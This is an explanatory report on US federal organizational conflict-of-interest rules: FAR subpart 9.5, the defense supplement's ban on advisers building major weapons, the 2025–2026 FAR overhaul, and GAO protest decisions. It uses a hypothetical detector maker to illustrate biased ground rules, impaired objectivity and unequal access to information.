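# Organizational conflict-of-interest rules for government advisers that also sell to government

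## What the rules guard against and which version is in force

Some companies that know a market well enough to advise US government agencies on it also sell in it. Organizational conflict-of-interest rules limit when one company may do both. Most of these rules are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing. Contracting officers, who have authority to sign contracts for the government, apply them before each award. The rules were developed with missile programs and management consultants in mind. They now raise the question of whether an AI lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, may advise officials on the risks of AI and also sell them its models.

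In a hypothetical case, a border agency wants two thousand handheld radiation detectors but has nobody on staff who understands them. It pays Northgate Instruments, a company that makes one, to write the test that every detector must pass. Northgate's engineers write a test they believe is sound. It gives high marks for sensitivity to faint sources, where Northgate's detector does well, and ignores battery life in the cold, where it does badly. Six months later the agency holds a competition, and Northgate bids and wins. Although nobody lied or took a bribe, the agency cannot tell whether it bought the best detector or the one that best fitted Northgate's test, and a rival with a hardier device has a reason not to bid next time.

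Northgate has an organizational conflict of interest, a situation in which a contractor's other work or interests could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage in competing for contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), contracting officers must deal with potential conflicts as well as actual ones, whether the conflict lies in the contract at hand or, as in Northgate's case, in a later purchase that the work will shape. When Northgate signed the contract to write the test, there was no competition yet to distort, which is why officials have to look for conflicts as early in a purchase as they can.

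### Three types of conflict and two principles

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears formal challenges to contract awards, sorted these conflicts into three types in its 1995 decision in *Aetna Government Health Plans*, and procurement lawyers still use those types.

*Biased ground rules* arise when a company helps set the requirements for a purchase it may later compete for, as Northgate did. In a less technical example from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a company designs a training plan for an agency's staff, and the agency puts the suggested curriculum into its request for proposals. That company is then barred from winning the training contract. *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a proposed rule published in the Federal Register by the three agencies that issue the FAR, describes the main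 worry as a company skewing the future competition in its own favor, "whether intentionally or not".

*Impaired objectivity* arises when a company's advice or evaluation could affect its own financial interests. Suppose a regulator hires a contractor to help build a system for evaluating license applications and to process the applications. If that contractor also consulted for an applicant, it would be helping to judge its own client. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency should bar it from consulting for any applicant during the contract and for a reasonable period afterwards.

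*Unequal access to information* arises when a company gains non-public information through government work that helps it win another contract. The regulation's example is a study of lasers in communications. The agency plans to ask firms doing laser research to share their proprietary results with the company carrying out the study. The contract must therefore require that company to sign agreements with those firms to protect their information, and not to use what it learns in any lasers it later sells to the government.

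A single contract can produce all three types of conflict. If Northgate also ran the test on its rivals' detectors, it would be grading its competitors and seeing their designs. Officials still need to tell the types apart, because a measure that deals with one may do nothing for another. For example, keeping rivals' data away from Northgate's sales staff would not make the test any fairer.

None of the three names appears in subpart 9.5. Its general rules, in section 9.505, rest on two principles:

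- preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment;
- preventing unfair competitive advantage.

Impaired objectivity falls under the principle about judgment, and unequal access under the one about advantage. Biased ground rules are harder to place. The 2025 proposal in the Federal Register treated them as a source of unfair competitive advantage. The current rule on specifications excludes the author from the later competition both to assure the government of unbiased advice and to avoid allegations of favoritism in the award. That seems the better account, because Northgate's customer received a doubtful test and its rivals faced unfair competition, and either problem alone would be a reason to act.

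Under Section 9.505, a competitor also may not hold proprietary information that it obtained from a government official without proper authorization. The same applies to source selection information (the non-public material officials use to choose a winner) if it is relevant to the contract, would help the company win, and is not available to every competitor.

Neither the rules nor the examples form a closed list. Conflicts may arise in situations that the drafters did not foresee, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation calls for "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion" in deciding whether a significant potential conflict exists and what to do about it. The scope is wide too. The subpart applies to any kind of acquisition and to nonprofit contractors as well as commercial ones, including nonprofits that the government largely paid to create. The drafters did single out four kinds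 of work as more likely to cause trouble:

- management support;
- consulting and other professional services;
- technical evaluation, or help with it;
- systems engineering and technical direction by a company without overall responsibility for developing or producing the system.

Purchases that fall under an agency's own conflict-of-interest statute are outside the subpart altogether.

### A company's interests and an official's interests

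These rules concern organizations, while a separate body of law covers the private interests of individuals. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars federal employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances. Part 3 of the FAR adds rules on improper business practices and on the personal conflicts of contractors' employees. Under those rules, according to the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, a contractor must prohibit the use of non-public information for personal gain and obtain a signed non-disclosure agreement from each covered employee.

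Complying with the personal rules does not rule out an organizational conflict. Even if no official in the border agency owned shares in Northgate and no Northgate engineer had a personal conflict to disclose, the company would still have a conflict because it earns money from the sale. Likewise, no restriction on a bidder's future contracts can remove the personal conflict of an official who owns shares in that bidder.

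### Origins in missile and space contracting

The rules began with the ballistic missile program. In 1954 the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company, to provide systems engineering and technical direction for its intercontinental missiles. This work includes determining a system's specifications and tests and directing the other contractors who build it. Since Ramo-Wooldridge would see those contractors' designs and steer their work, the Air Force barred it from producing hardware for the program. The arrangement became harder to defend in 1958, when Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a manufacturer, to form the company that became TRW. In 1960 the Air Force helped set up a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which took over much of the advisory work on missiles and space systems. The Defense Department issued general rules on organizational conflicts in a 1963 directive,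 and the FAR took up the subject in 1983. Systems engineering and technical direction still comes first among the general rules of subpart 9.5.

### Four layers of rules

A contracting officer today works with four layers of rules. The top layer is statutes. Subpart 9.5 implements a section of the 1989 defense appropriations act. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9*, Koses (2025), the senior procurement executive of the General Services Administration (GSA), lists other laws behind Part 9, including one on ethics safeguards for contractor conflicts and one on standards for consultants. The next layer is the FAR, which the Defense Department, GSA and NASA issue jointly and which applies across the executive agencies.

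Agencies then add their own supplements, which can be stricter. The Defense Department's is the most developed. The current version, attached to the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*, has special rules for major weapons programs. A company that provides systems engineering and technical assistance for such a program may not take part in developing or producing the weapon, with one narrow exception, and officials cannot waive the ban. A separate section on consulting firms implements a 2023 statute and defines "covered foreign entities", which include the Chinese and Russian governments. Both sets of rules take precedence over subpart 9.5 where they are inconsistent with it.

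The last layer is the contract itself, which is often what restricts a company in practice. When an award comes with a restriction on future work, the contracting officer must include a clause stating the restriction's nature and duration. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the duration must be reasonable and end on a specific date or at an identifiable event. A clause for Northgate might bar it from supplying detectors, as prime contractor or subcontractor, until the end of the first production contract based on its test. The clauses a company has already signed are the first place to check what it may sell next year.

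### The text that applies in December 2026

For most agencies, the version in force is the text of subpart 9.5 that the FAR Council, the interagency body in charge of the regulation, released in August 2025. Its wording differs slightly from the published FAR, but its substance is almost the same. The revision took fifteen years, and most of the larger changes that officials proposed during that time have not taken effect.

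The Defense Department, GSA and NASA proposed a rewrite of the conflict rules on April 26, 2011. They withdrew it on March 19, 2021, and later explained in the Federal Register that time had passed and circumstances might have changed. In an act of December 27, 2022, Congress directed the FAR Council to update the definitions, examples and contract clauses on organizational conflicts. The three agencies proposed a rule to carry out the act on January 15, 2025. It would move the subject from Part 9, on contractor qualifications, to Part 3, beside the rules on personal conflicts.

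Three months later, on April 15, 2025, Executive Order 14275 required the entire FAR to be simplified. The FAR Council divided the work into two phases. In the first, it posted model text part by part, which agencies could adopt immediately through class deviations, which are formal agency decisions to use text that differs from the published FAR. A class deviation doesn't require public comment beforehand. The Council announced the model text for Part 9 on August 21, 2025, in its notice *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025).

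In that exercise, the Council removed two other subparts of Part 9, on contractor team arrangements and on defense production pools, and heavily streamlined three more. It kept Subpart 9.5 with "plain language edits", according to Koses. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a line-by-line comparison of the old and new wording, confirms this. In the general rules and the duties of contracting officers, the usual change is from "shall" to "must", but the bans on supplying a system after directing its engineering, and on supplying items after writing complete specifications for them, kept their "shall not". The section numbers stayed the same, so 9.505 refers to the same rule in either version.

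The Council's omissions from the model text had more effect than its edits. It did not take up the January 2025 proposal when it revised Part 3. When the Department of Commerce (2025) adopted that part, it told its staff that the material would follow in "subsequent policy". Almost four years after Congress asked for definitions of biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information, subpart 9.5 still defines none of them, and officials who want the three types spelled out must consult GAO's decisions.

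Agencies adopted the Part 9 text on different dates. GSA's deviation took effect on November 3, 2025. The Department of Defense told its contracting officers to use the new text in place of the codified one from February 17, 2026, along with a revised defense supplement. The law firm Wiley (2026) reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that virtually all federal agencies had adopted the model deviations by September 2026. The published FAR still has the older wording, even in the edition effective March 13, 2026. Someone who looks up subpart 9.5 in the official code is therefore reading a text that many contracting officers have been told not to use, though the two versions would seldom lead to different answers about organizational conflicts of interest.

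The second phase is formal rulemaking, with public comment, to make the overhaul permanent. On September 18, 2026, the FAR Council published proposed rules covering sixteen parts of the regulation. One of them, FAR Case 2026-011, covers Parts 9, 27 and 47. Comments were due on October 19, and the Council gave no date for final rules. Wiley expects four more proposals before the end of the year, and its tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, lists no final rule as of its newest entry, dated September 25, 2026. Case 2026-011, including any changes it would make to subpart 9.5, is not binding until the Council issues a final rule.

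Anyone planning a purchase for 2027 should still compare its text with the version now in use. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* notes that in this phase the Council has gone further than its model text and has sometimes included other pending rulemakings. The January 2025 proposal on organizational conflicts could return this way, through Part 9 or Part 3. If it does, the regulation would name the three types, and subpart 9.5 might be left empty. Otherwise, the permanent FAR may keep conflict rules that read much as they did in the 1980s, with no regulation yet implementing the 2022 act.

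The older versions would still matter for some time after a final rule. Wiley notes in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* that a company may hold some contracts under the original FAR, others under the deviation text and eventually others under the final rule. If a company accepted a restriction on future work in 2024, that restriction lasts until the date or event stated in its clause, even if the wording of the regulation behind it has changed.

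## Separating system engineering and specification writing from supply

Two of the general rules in subpart 9.5 stop a company from selling what it helped the government define. Section 9.505-1 covers companies that direct the engineering of a system, as Ramo-Wooldridge did for the Air Force's missiles. Section 9.505-2 covers companies that write the specifications or the work statement for a purchase, as Northgate did with its detector test.

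Under either rule, the ban applies if the company held the role and no exception fits. A contracting officer does not need evidence that the company favored its own products, so most of the work is establishing what the company did and for which system.

### The test for companies that direct engineering

Section 9.505-1 applies to a contractor that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system but lacks overall contractual responsibility for developing it, for integrating, assembling and checking it, or for producing it. That contractor may not supply the system or any of its major components, or work as a subcontractor or consultant to a company that does.

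The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines each kind of work by a list of tasks. Systems engineering means a combination of "substantially all" of these:

- setting specifications;
- finding and resolving interface problems (how the parts fit together);
- writing test requirements;
- evaluating test data;
- supervising the design.

Technical direction means a combination of substantially all of four others:

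- writing work statements;
- setting parameters;
- directing what other contractors do;
- settling technical disputes.

The regulation gives no number for "substantially all". A contractor that performs four of the five engineering tasks and three of the four direction tasks would probably meet the threshold. Northgate wrote one test, which is well below it, so any ban on its bidding has to be based on section 9.505-2.

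Read literally, the rule applies only to a company that provides both systems engineering and technical direction. A company that did all five engineering tasks while agency staff directed the other contractors would then fall outside the ban. A contracting officer should still hesitate to let it bid, because it would have set the specifications and judged the test results. Section 9.505 allows for conflicts like this one that its numbered rules do not describe.

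Under the condition about overall responsibility, a shipbuilder contracted to deliver a whole submarine may install its own pumps. The shipbuilder also sets specifications and directs subcontractors, but it has promised the Navy a working submarine. A company hired only for engineering and technical direction has made no such promise, and the agency relies on its judgment of other companies' work. The regulation does not give a reason for the distinction, but presumably it is that a bad pump costs the shipbuilder money and the Navy knows it is dealing with a seller. That reasoning is weaker under a cost-reimbursement contract, where the government may pay for much of the repair.

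### Where the system ends

The scope of the ban depends on how officials define "the system". In the regulation's main example, a company agrees to provide systems engineering and technical direction for the powerplant of a group of Navy submarines, including the turbines, drive shafts and propellers. The company may not supply any part of the powerplant, but it may supply fire control or navigation equipment for the same submarines, because the system is the powerplant and the company had no say over the rest of the submarine.

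The example limits this freedom to components "unrelated to the powerplant", which leaves some hard cases. Suppose the company also makes the console from which the crew controls engine speed. The console sits beside the navigation gear in the control room, but its requirements depend on the turbines. The company decided how the two connect and could have favored its own console. An officer should treat the console as part of the powerplant because the company's engineering decisions determined its requirements. That matters more than where a component sits or which budget pays for it.

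In another example, Company A directs the engineering of system X, which the agency cancels partway through. The agency later develops system Y for the same purposes "but in a fundamentally different fashion", with Company B directing the engineering. Company A may supply system Y or its components.

Whether the ban applies depends on system Y's design and on who directed its engineering. If system Y reused the architecture of system X, Company A would be bidding to meet requirements it had helped to set. If Company A had also directed the engineering of system Y, the ban would apply again because of that work. Agencies often restart programs under new names, so the officer has to compare the two designs.

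### Writing specifications and work statements

Many advisers never direct engineering work but write a document that a purchase depends on. A specification describes the item the agency wants, and a work statement describes what the winning contractor must do or deliver. Section 9.505-2 has a separate ban for the writers of each.

| | Specifications | Work statements |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the ban | Preparing and furnishing complete specifications for nondevelopmental items, for use in a competition | Preparing a work statement for a competition, helping to prepare it, or providing material that leads to it "directly, predictably, and without delay" |
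| What the company may not supply | The items, as prime contractor or subcontractor | The system, its major components or the services |
| Minimum length | The initial production contract | None stated |
| Exceptions | The company gave data on its own product at the government's request; industry representatives worked under government control; the company did the development work | The company is the sole source; it took part in development and design; more than one contractor helped prepare the statement |

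Nondevelopmental items are, roughly, products that already exist and need at most minor changes. Northgate's test covered detectors that several companies already sold, and the agency used the test in a competition, so the remaining question is whether it amounted to "complete" specifications. The test determined which detectors the agency would accept, but officials may have added weight limits and delivery terms themselves. If an officer concluded that the specifications were only partial, this ban would not apply. The ban on work statements still might, because helping to prepare one is enough to trigger it.

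Two examples in the Federal Acquisition Regulation illustrate the bans. In one, a company prepares data system specifications and performance criteria for an agency that is about to buy commercial computer hardware. Officials should exclude the company from the first hardware purchase that follows. In the other, a company defines the performance characteristics that an agency will require of rocket fuels the company did not develop. Both sides know when they sign that the agency will use the results to choose a developer or producer competitively. The company is barred from that later contract.

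The rocket fuel example helps explain "directly, predictably, and without delay", because both parties knew at signing how the agency would use the work. A general survey of propellants that officials happened to consult five years later would probably not meet that standard.

#### Exceptions for specifications

A company may still sell its product to the government after providing data on it at the government's request, even if the agency paid for the data. If the border agency had only asked Northgate for the specifications of its detector, Northgate could have bid. Officials would at least have known whose product the data described. They could still have made the competition unfair by copying the data into the solicitation, but the remedy for that is to rewrite the requirements.

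The exception for industry representatives covers companies that help officials prepare, refine or coordinate specifications under government supervision and control. In the regulation's example, XYZ Tool Company and PQR Machinery Company do this on behalf of the American Tool Institute, and both may supply the item. The government must actually control the work. The border agency had nobody on staff who understood radiation detectors, so its officials could have chaired the meetings but could not have judged the draft. Agencies in that position have the weakest claim to this exception, even though they most need outside help.

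#### Exceptions for work statements

A sole-source supplier may write the work statement because it has no rival to disadvantage, and excluding it would leave the agency with no supplier. The supplier can still specify more than the agency needs, or write requirements that only it can meet. To keep a company from making itself the sole source this way, an officer should establish that there is only one supplier before the company starts writing.

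When several contractors have worked on a statement, each may catch another's bias. The regulation sets no minimum share of the work, so a second company could satisfy the wording by only proofreading the draft, which would add almost no protection. Two companies with similar products could also agree on requirements that shut out a third. Meeting the exception removes the automatic ban, but an officer who sees either problem can still impose a restriction under the general principles of section 9.505.

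### Why developers may bid

Both bans exempt companies that did the development work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies normally choose the firms with the most advanced work in a field and expect them to design around what they already know. Such a firm can often start production sooner and with more knowledge than its rivals, which affects the time and quality of production. The government may also have paid for the development. The regulation treats the developer's competitive advantage as unavoidable and therefore not unfair.

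This argument is sound for production. If the Navy pays a company for four years to develop a new sonar, barring that company from producing it would mean teaching another company what the first already knows. Many of the best firms would also refuse development contracts if they could not bid for production, where most of the money usually is.

The argument is mostly about unfair advantage, not biased judgment. A developer's specifications describe its own design, and a rival with a different design will struggle to meet them. That matters less if the agency chose the developer in an open competition, because rivals could compete then and officials have settled on the design. It matters more if the development contract was small or awarded without competition, and officials now want to compare different designs.

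An agency can sometimes avoid giving the developer this advantage by paying two companies to develop competing versions, or by buying the rights to the technical data and sharing the data with other bidders. The regulation mentions government funding in the developer's favor, but that funding can make sharing easier, because an agency that paid for the work may already hold some of those rights. The exemption is therefore easiest to justify when the agency wants more of the particular design it paid for.

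The exemption also requires the specification to stay tied to the design the company developed. In the regulation's example, a company develops new electronic equipment and prepares specifications "as a result of this development", so it may supply the equipment. Northgate had also developed a detector, but at its own expense, and its test applied to every manufacturer's detectors. If developing a similar product were enough, the exemption would cover almost every manufacturer capable of writing a good specification.

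### How long an exclusion lasts

The exclusion must last long enough to prevent the bias or unfair advantage, and that period varies widely. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, for example, a restriction might end when the agency awards the first production contract based on the company's specifications or work statement. If the company directed a system's engineering, the restriction might instead last for the system's entire life, which can be decades for a submarine powerplant.

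The example of ending the exclusion at award does not work for complete specifications, because section 9.505-2 requires the exclusion to last at least as long as the initial production contract. A clause that lifted the ban at award would let the company that wrote the specifications join the winner as a subcontractor the next day. An officer should use the longer period for complete specifications and keep the shorter one for work statements, where the rule sets no minimum.

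A long restriction can remain in force after the officials who wrote it have left. If another contracting office takes over the purchase during that time, the original office must notify it of the restriction and send a copy of the contract that contains it. Companies also have reason to keep track, because the penalties for breaching such a clause range from termination for default to debarment from government work, according to *Conflict and Intrigue in Government Contracts*, a guide for procurement lawyers (Szeliga, 2006).

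### The stricter rule for major weapons programs

Congress went further for the largest weapons programs in section 207 of its 2009 weapons acquisition reform act, and some large defense contractors sold their advisory units as a result. The Defense Department implements section 207 through section 209.571 of its supplement. The rule covers major defense acquisition programs and earlier-stage programs that officials have identified as likely to become major ones.

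"Systems engineering and technical assistance" triggers this ban, and it is a broader category than the FAR's "systems engineering and technical direction". The Department of Defense gives ten examples, including deriving requirements, assessing technologies, estimating costs, analyzing risks and evaluating contractors' performance. A combination of these activities can trigger the ban, even if a firm does not do substantially all of them. A firm that only estimates costs and assesses risks for a new missile would fall outside section 9.505-1 but could fall within the defense rule. The definition excludes the work of design and development contractors, and work statements that industry representatives prepare under government control.

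#### Who may not build the weapon

The contract for the advisory work must prohibit the contractor, and any affiliate, from taking part in the weapon's development or production as a contractor or major subcontractor. A subcontract counts as major in either of two cases:

- it is worth at least 10 percent of the contract above it and also reaches the threshold at which companies must certify their cost data;
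- it is worth at least $55 million.

On a $200 million contract, a $20 million subcontract would be major. On contracts above $550 million, the fixed threshold of $55 million applies because it is less than a tenth of the total.

The defense rule is narrower on this point than section 9.505-1, which bars subcontracts of any size with a supplier. A company covered by both rules may still be barred from small subcontracts, because the defense rule overrides subpart 9.5 only where the two are inconsistent, and a company can comply with both by taking no such subcontracts.

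The express mention of affiliates settles whether they are covered, which sections 9.505-1 and 9.505-2 leave open. Where the text leaves this open, contracting officers rely on GAO's decisions. As Szeliga notes, GAO held in *Aetna* that there was "no basis to distinguish between a firm and its affiliates", at least for biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. A merger can therefore create a conflict in work that neither company had reason to worry about before. While Titan Corporation was negotiating a merger with Lockheed Martin, it stopped work on some programs in which Lockheed was also involved and sold others.

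#### Independent advice and the exception

The rule also requires the department to get advice on the architecture and systems engineering of these programs from sources independent of the program's contractor. These sources include federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations run under long-term agreements with agencies.

Officials cannot waive the ban on building the weapon, but the head of the contracting activity, a senior procurement official, may make an exception after finding that:

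- the department needs the expertise of the highly qualified company that is about to win the advisory contract;
- under an agreed plan for resolving the conflict, the company can give objective advice without any limit on its later role.

The official may not delegate this decision. A company that wants the exception must submit its plan with its offer, and the plan becomes a material requirement of the contract. If the company breaches the plan, the department can bar it and its affiliates from building the weapon.

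A waiver accepts that a conflict remains, while the exception requires a finding that the advice will be unbiased. This difference matters only to the extent that the finding is reliable. The company that most wants to build the weapon often has the expertise the department needs, so the expertise condition will screen out few strong applicants, and preventing biased advice will depend almost entirely on the plan.

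Where this ban does not apply, department policy is that officials should generally resolve conflicts in ways that preserve access to experienced contractors and do not shrink the pool of bidders unnecessarily. On any acquisition above $1 billion, the officer must brief the department's senior procurement executive before finding a company's plan unacceptable.

#### What the 2026 rewrite kept

The 2026 overhaul left the defense rule almost unchanged. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update*, a procurement law blog post, quotes the department's announcement that its new deviations retain department-specific direction that comes from statutes. Consistent with that announcement, the current text retains the ban, its reach to affiliates, the prohibition on waivers, the exception, the duty to seek independent advice and the $1 billion briefing from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement's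 *Subpart 209.5—Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2013).

Most of the changes are in style. For example, "per se restrictions" became "across-the-board restrictions", and the new text spells out some definitions that the 2013 text left to a contract clause. For the exclusion of industry representatives, both versions cite the FAR paragraph on companies that took part in development and design, which appears to be a mistake. It probably makes no practical difference, because the supplement also describes the excluded work in words.

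### Lead system integrators

Section 9.505-1 does not cover a company with overall responsibility for a system, which leaves a gap when that company builds little of the system itself. The Defense Department calls such a company a lead system integrator "with system responsibility". It is the prime contractor for developing or producing a major system, but at the time of award it is not expected to do a substantial portion of the work. "Substantial" may refer to the work's dollar value or to how critical it is. An integrator "without system responsibility" has a services contract, mainly to help run the acquisition through work closely tied to the government's own decision-making.

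In both cases the integrator chooses or oversees the companies that do the building, and could steer work to itself. A statute, 10 U.S.C. 4292, therefore bars it from having any direct financial interest in developing or building any individual system or element of the larger whole. The Department of Defense allows two exceptions:

- The Secretary of Defense certifies to the armed services committees of Congress that the department chose the company competitively to build the element in question, and took appropriate steps to prevent a conflict in the selection.
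- A subcontractor chose the integrator as a lower-tier supplier, through a process over which the integrator had no control.

The ban continues while the company performs the integrator's role. If the company acquires, or plans to acquire, a prohibited interest during that time, it must notify the contracting officer immediately. The officer may terminate the contract for default if the company cannot remove or mitigate the interest.

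Since October 1, 2010, Congress has also allowed the department to award a new integrator contract for a major system only to a company that was already doing that work on the same system before January 28, 2008. No company can meet that condition for a system begun after that 2008 date, so the rules on integrators now matter mainly for older programs.

The problem persists because a prime contractor that builds much of a weapon can also favor its own divisions. On major programs, officers must consider any proposal by a prime contractor to give a major subsystem to a business unit or affiliate of the same parent company. The supplement singles out software integration and the development of proprietary software architecture. A company that controls the architecture can make it hard for others to later supply parts that connect to it.

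### Common errors in applying these rules

The most serious mistake is to define the system too narrowly. Suppose the border agency hires Northgate to direct the engineering of a whole detection network, with handheld detectors, portals that scan trucks, and software that combines the readings. The officer, who knows Northgate as a maker of handheld detectors, writes a clause that bars it from supplying only those. A year later, Northgate wins the contract for the portals, whose parameters it had set. The officer should have defined the system by the work the agency was paying Northgate to do rather than by the products Northgate already sold.

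Defining the system too broadly also harms the agency. If the clause barred Northgate from selling the agency anything, the agency would lose a bidder for parcel scanners that have no connection to the network. Companies with useful expertise might decline to advise an agency if doing so meant they could no longer sell to it.

Officers can also miss a conflict by looking at one contract at a time. A company might set parameters under one order, evaluate test data under another and settle disputes between contractors under a third, so that no single order includes substantially all of the listed tasks. But section 9.505-1 concerns what a contractor provides "for a system", so the officer should consider the company's work on that system across all its orders.

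The FAR and defense categories are also easy to confuse because their names are similar. Szeliga's summary of section 9.505-1 abbreviates systems engineering and technical direction as "SETA", which usually stands for the defense category, systems engineering and technical assistance. On a major weapons program, someone who checks a company's tasks only against the FAR list may clear the company when the defense rule would bar it.

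The last error is to write a clause that covers only bidding. Section 9.505-1 bars a company from consulting for a supplier, but the ban on specification writers covers only work as a prime contractor or subcontractor. Unless the clause for Northgate also covers consulting, a rival could win the detector contract and then pay Northgate for advice on passing Northgate's own test.

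## Testing for biased judgment and unfair access to information

The bans on companies that direct engineering or write specifications apply once a contracting officer establishes what the company did. Biased judgment and unfair access to information are harder to test for, because nearly every contractor gives its customer some advice and knows things that its rivals don't. The officer has to connect the advice to the adviser's income, or the information to a later competition.

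### Comparing a contractor's tasks with its income

To test for impaired objectivity, an officer can list every task on which the company will judge, test or recommend something, then list what the company and its affiliates sell and who buys it. For each task, the officer asks whether a different answer could raise or lower income from any of those sales.

Suppose the border agency has bought detectors from several manufacturers and now wants to hire Northgate to help run the program. The comparison might look like this:

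| Northgate's task | Income its answer could affect | Impaired objectivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Score bids for the next batch of detectors | Its own sales | Yes |
| Find out why a detector missed a radioactive source | Later sales of that model and of its competitors | Yes, whoever made the detector |
| Advise on dividing the budget between detectors and X-ray machines | Sales of all detectors, including its own | Yes |
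| Teach inspectors to use each model | Its own sales, if instructors compare the models | Depends on the syllabus |
| Record serial numbers on delivery | None | No |

Rivals' products count as well as Northgate's own, since Northgate may gain sales by rating a rival's product poorly. The officer does not have to predict that Northgate would do so, because the FAR's general definition of an organizational conflict of interest, which Szeliga quotes, covers a company that is "unable or potentially unable" to give impartial advice.

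### Evaluating offers

Section 9.505-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers the most obvious case, in which an agency pays a company to evaluate the company's own offers or a competitor's. The agency may not award that contract "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity", but the section does not describe the safeguards. It also leaves out affiliates, which were the whole problem in *Aetna*, the 1995 decision in which GAO named the three types of conflict.

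GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995) describes a military health program's purchase of managed care in California and Hawaii under a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. About five employees of a consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, did much of the evaluation of the bidders' costs. One bidder, QualMed, planned to pay about $183 million to a mental health company with the same parent company as Lewin-VHI.

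Officials knew about the connection and let the consultants stay, but had another firm score one part of the mental health proposals. Lewin-VHI's staff still scored other parts, including their affiliate's. They also acted as "devil's advocates" in meetings about the other firm's scores, some of which changed as a result. QualMed and a competitor, Foundation, nearly tied, and officials chose QualMed.

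GAO found no evidence that the consultants had favored anyone, but it sustained the protests (ruled for the companies that had challenged the award) and recommended that the program end QualMed's contract. The affiliate had $183 million at stake, and the evaluation was largely subjective because the probable cost of each proposal depended on whether the consultants believed the bidder could manage care as it promised. Bias in that kind of judgment would be very hard to detect afterwards. Keeping the two affiliates' staffs apart did not remove the conflict, because the interest belonged to the companies, not the individual evaluators.

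The size of the financial interest also mattered. Two years earlier, another affiliate of Lewin-VHI had been due to supply software to Foundation for less than $3 million over about five years, an amount that GAO called *de minimis*, or too small to matter. The mental health subcontract was more than fifty times larger. Program officials did not fully appreciate the difference because they relied on a document from the affiliated companies that left out the dollar figure. The document also said that the two companies shared no officers, but they had the same corporate secretary and shared three of the four directors on their boards.

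### Advising on policy and regulation

An adviser can have a conflict of interest even if it never sees a bid. In 2005 the Defense Information Systems Agency awarded ITT, a manufacturer of radios and radar, two contracts for advice on the radio spectrum. The military competes with businesses and foreign governments for frequencies, and ITT sold equipment to all of them. Alion, a competitor, protested both awards. It and its predecessors had held one of the contracts for more than forty years.

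Agency officials estimated that the conflict would arise 7.3 percent of the time under a $33.8 million order for help with spectrum policy, and in at most 15 percent of the work under the other contract, for engineering services. GAO rejected both estimates on January 9, 2006, in two decisions, each titled *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (2006). In the decision on policy work, the support for the 7.3 percent figure was a three-page document whose writers admitted to "limited knowledge" of ITT. The engineer responsible for the figure testified that it came partly from experience with earlier contracts, although the agency had described the new work as very different.

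Officials made a more basic error in the engineering contract. They looked only for tasks connected with the award of a federal contract, so they found no conflict in having ITT investigate radio interference, even though ITT had acknowledged that it might have to investigate its own products. Officials also wrote that advice on spectrum policy was "not viewed as a risk for any contractor bias". GAO disagreed, because a decision about who may use which frequencies could affect ITT's sales, its competitors' sales, and the interests of ITT's customers.

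The two rulings make the test much broader than section 9.505-3. The income at risk can come from private or foreign buyers, and the agency receiving the advice does not have to be buying anything from the adviser.

The agency then redid its analysis for the engineering contract, and its second attempt is a good model for other officers. For each ITT division, it identified spectrum-related products, competitors, customers and business partners, then compared those interests with each task in the solicitation. Finally, it reviewed every project Alion had carried out under the old contract in the previous fiscal year, judged which would have created a conflict for ITT, and added up the value of those projects.

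On that basis, officials estimated that nearly a third of the work could create a conflict. They kept ITT anyway and planned to give those tasks to subcontractors. Alion protested again, but GAO denied the protest in September 2006 in *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (2006) because Alion could not identify any significant product or interest that the agency had missed. The agency won even though its new estimate was about twice the 15 percent it had given when it lost the earlier protest. GAO was mainly judging whether officials had looked at what ITT sold, which they had failed to do in the first round.

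In the FAR's licensing example, the conflict would come from consulting fees. The regulator's contractor may sell nothing that needs a license, but a fee from one applicant would give it a reason to approve that client's application or find fault with a competitor's. The same concern arose over McKinsey, which worked for the Food and Drug Administration while also advising opioid makers.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's ban on consulting covers "any of the applicants", including those whose applications the contractor never handles. This makes sense because the contractor also helps design the system, and a design can favor one class of applicant over another. The ban also continues after the contract ends. Otherwise, the contractor could treat an applicant leniently in the hope of being hired next.

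The example does not address earlier clients. A contractor that finished advising an applicant a month before starting work for the regulator would comply with the example's wording but might review an application it had helped write. An officer should treat that as a conflict under the general principle about roles that might bias a contractor's judgment.

### Reviewing the company's own work

A contractor may also have to review work that it did under another contract. In GAO's *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc.* (2008), the Drug Enforcement Administration chose SRA to operate and maintain its computer systems. SRA already had a contract to design changes to the main system, and as operator it would comment on its own designs.

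SRA would not sell hardware or software as a result of its comments on its own designs, and it would not be paid to carry out those designs. Nortel, the losing bidder, argued that SRA might still "subconsciously pull its punches", because repeatedly criticizing its own work would damage its standing with the customer. GAO agreed, finding that SRA's interest in its performance ratings and its chances in later competitions was enough to create a potential conflict.

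The agency made two common arguments. It argued that reviews took only about 2 percent of the contractor's time. One of its own witnesses put the figure at 10 to 15 percent, and GAO added that the conflict would need attention even if the reviews took little time. The agency also argued that its own staff made the final decisions. But the same witness had testified that it would be "negligent" to decide without the operator's view, and officials who need advice are likely to be influenced by it.

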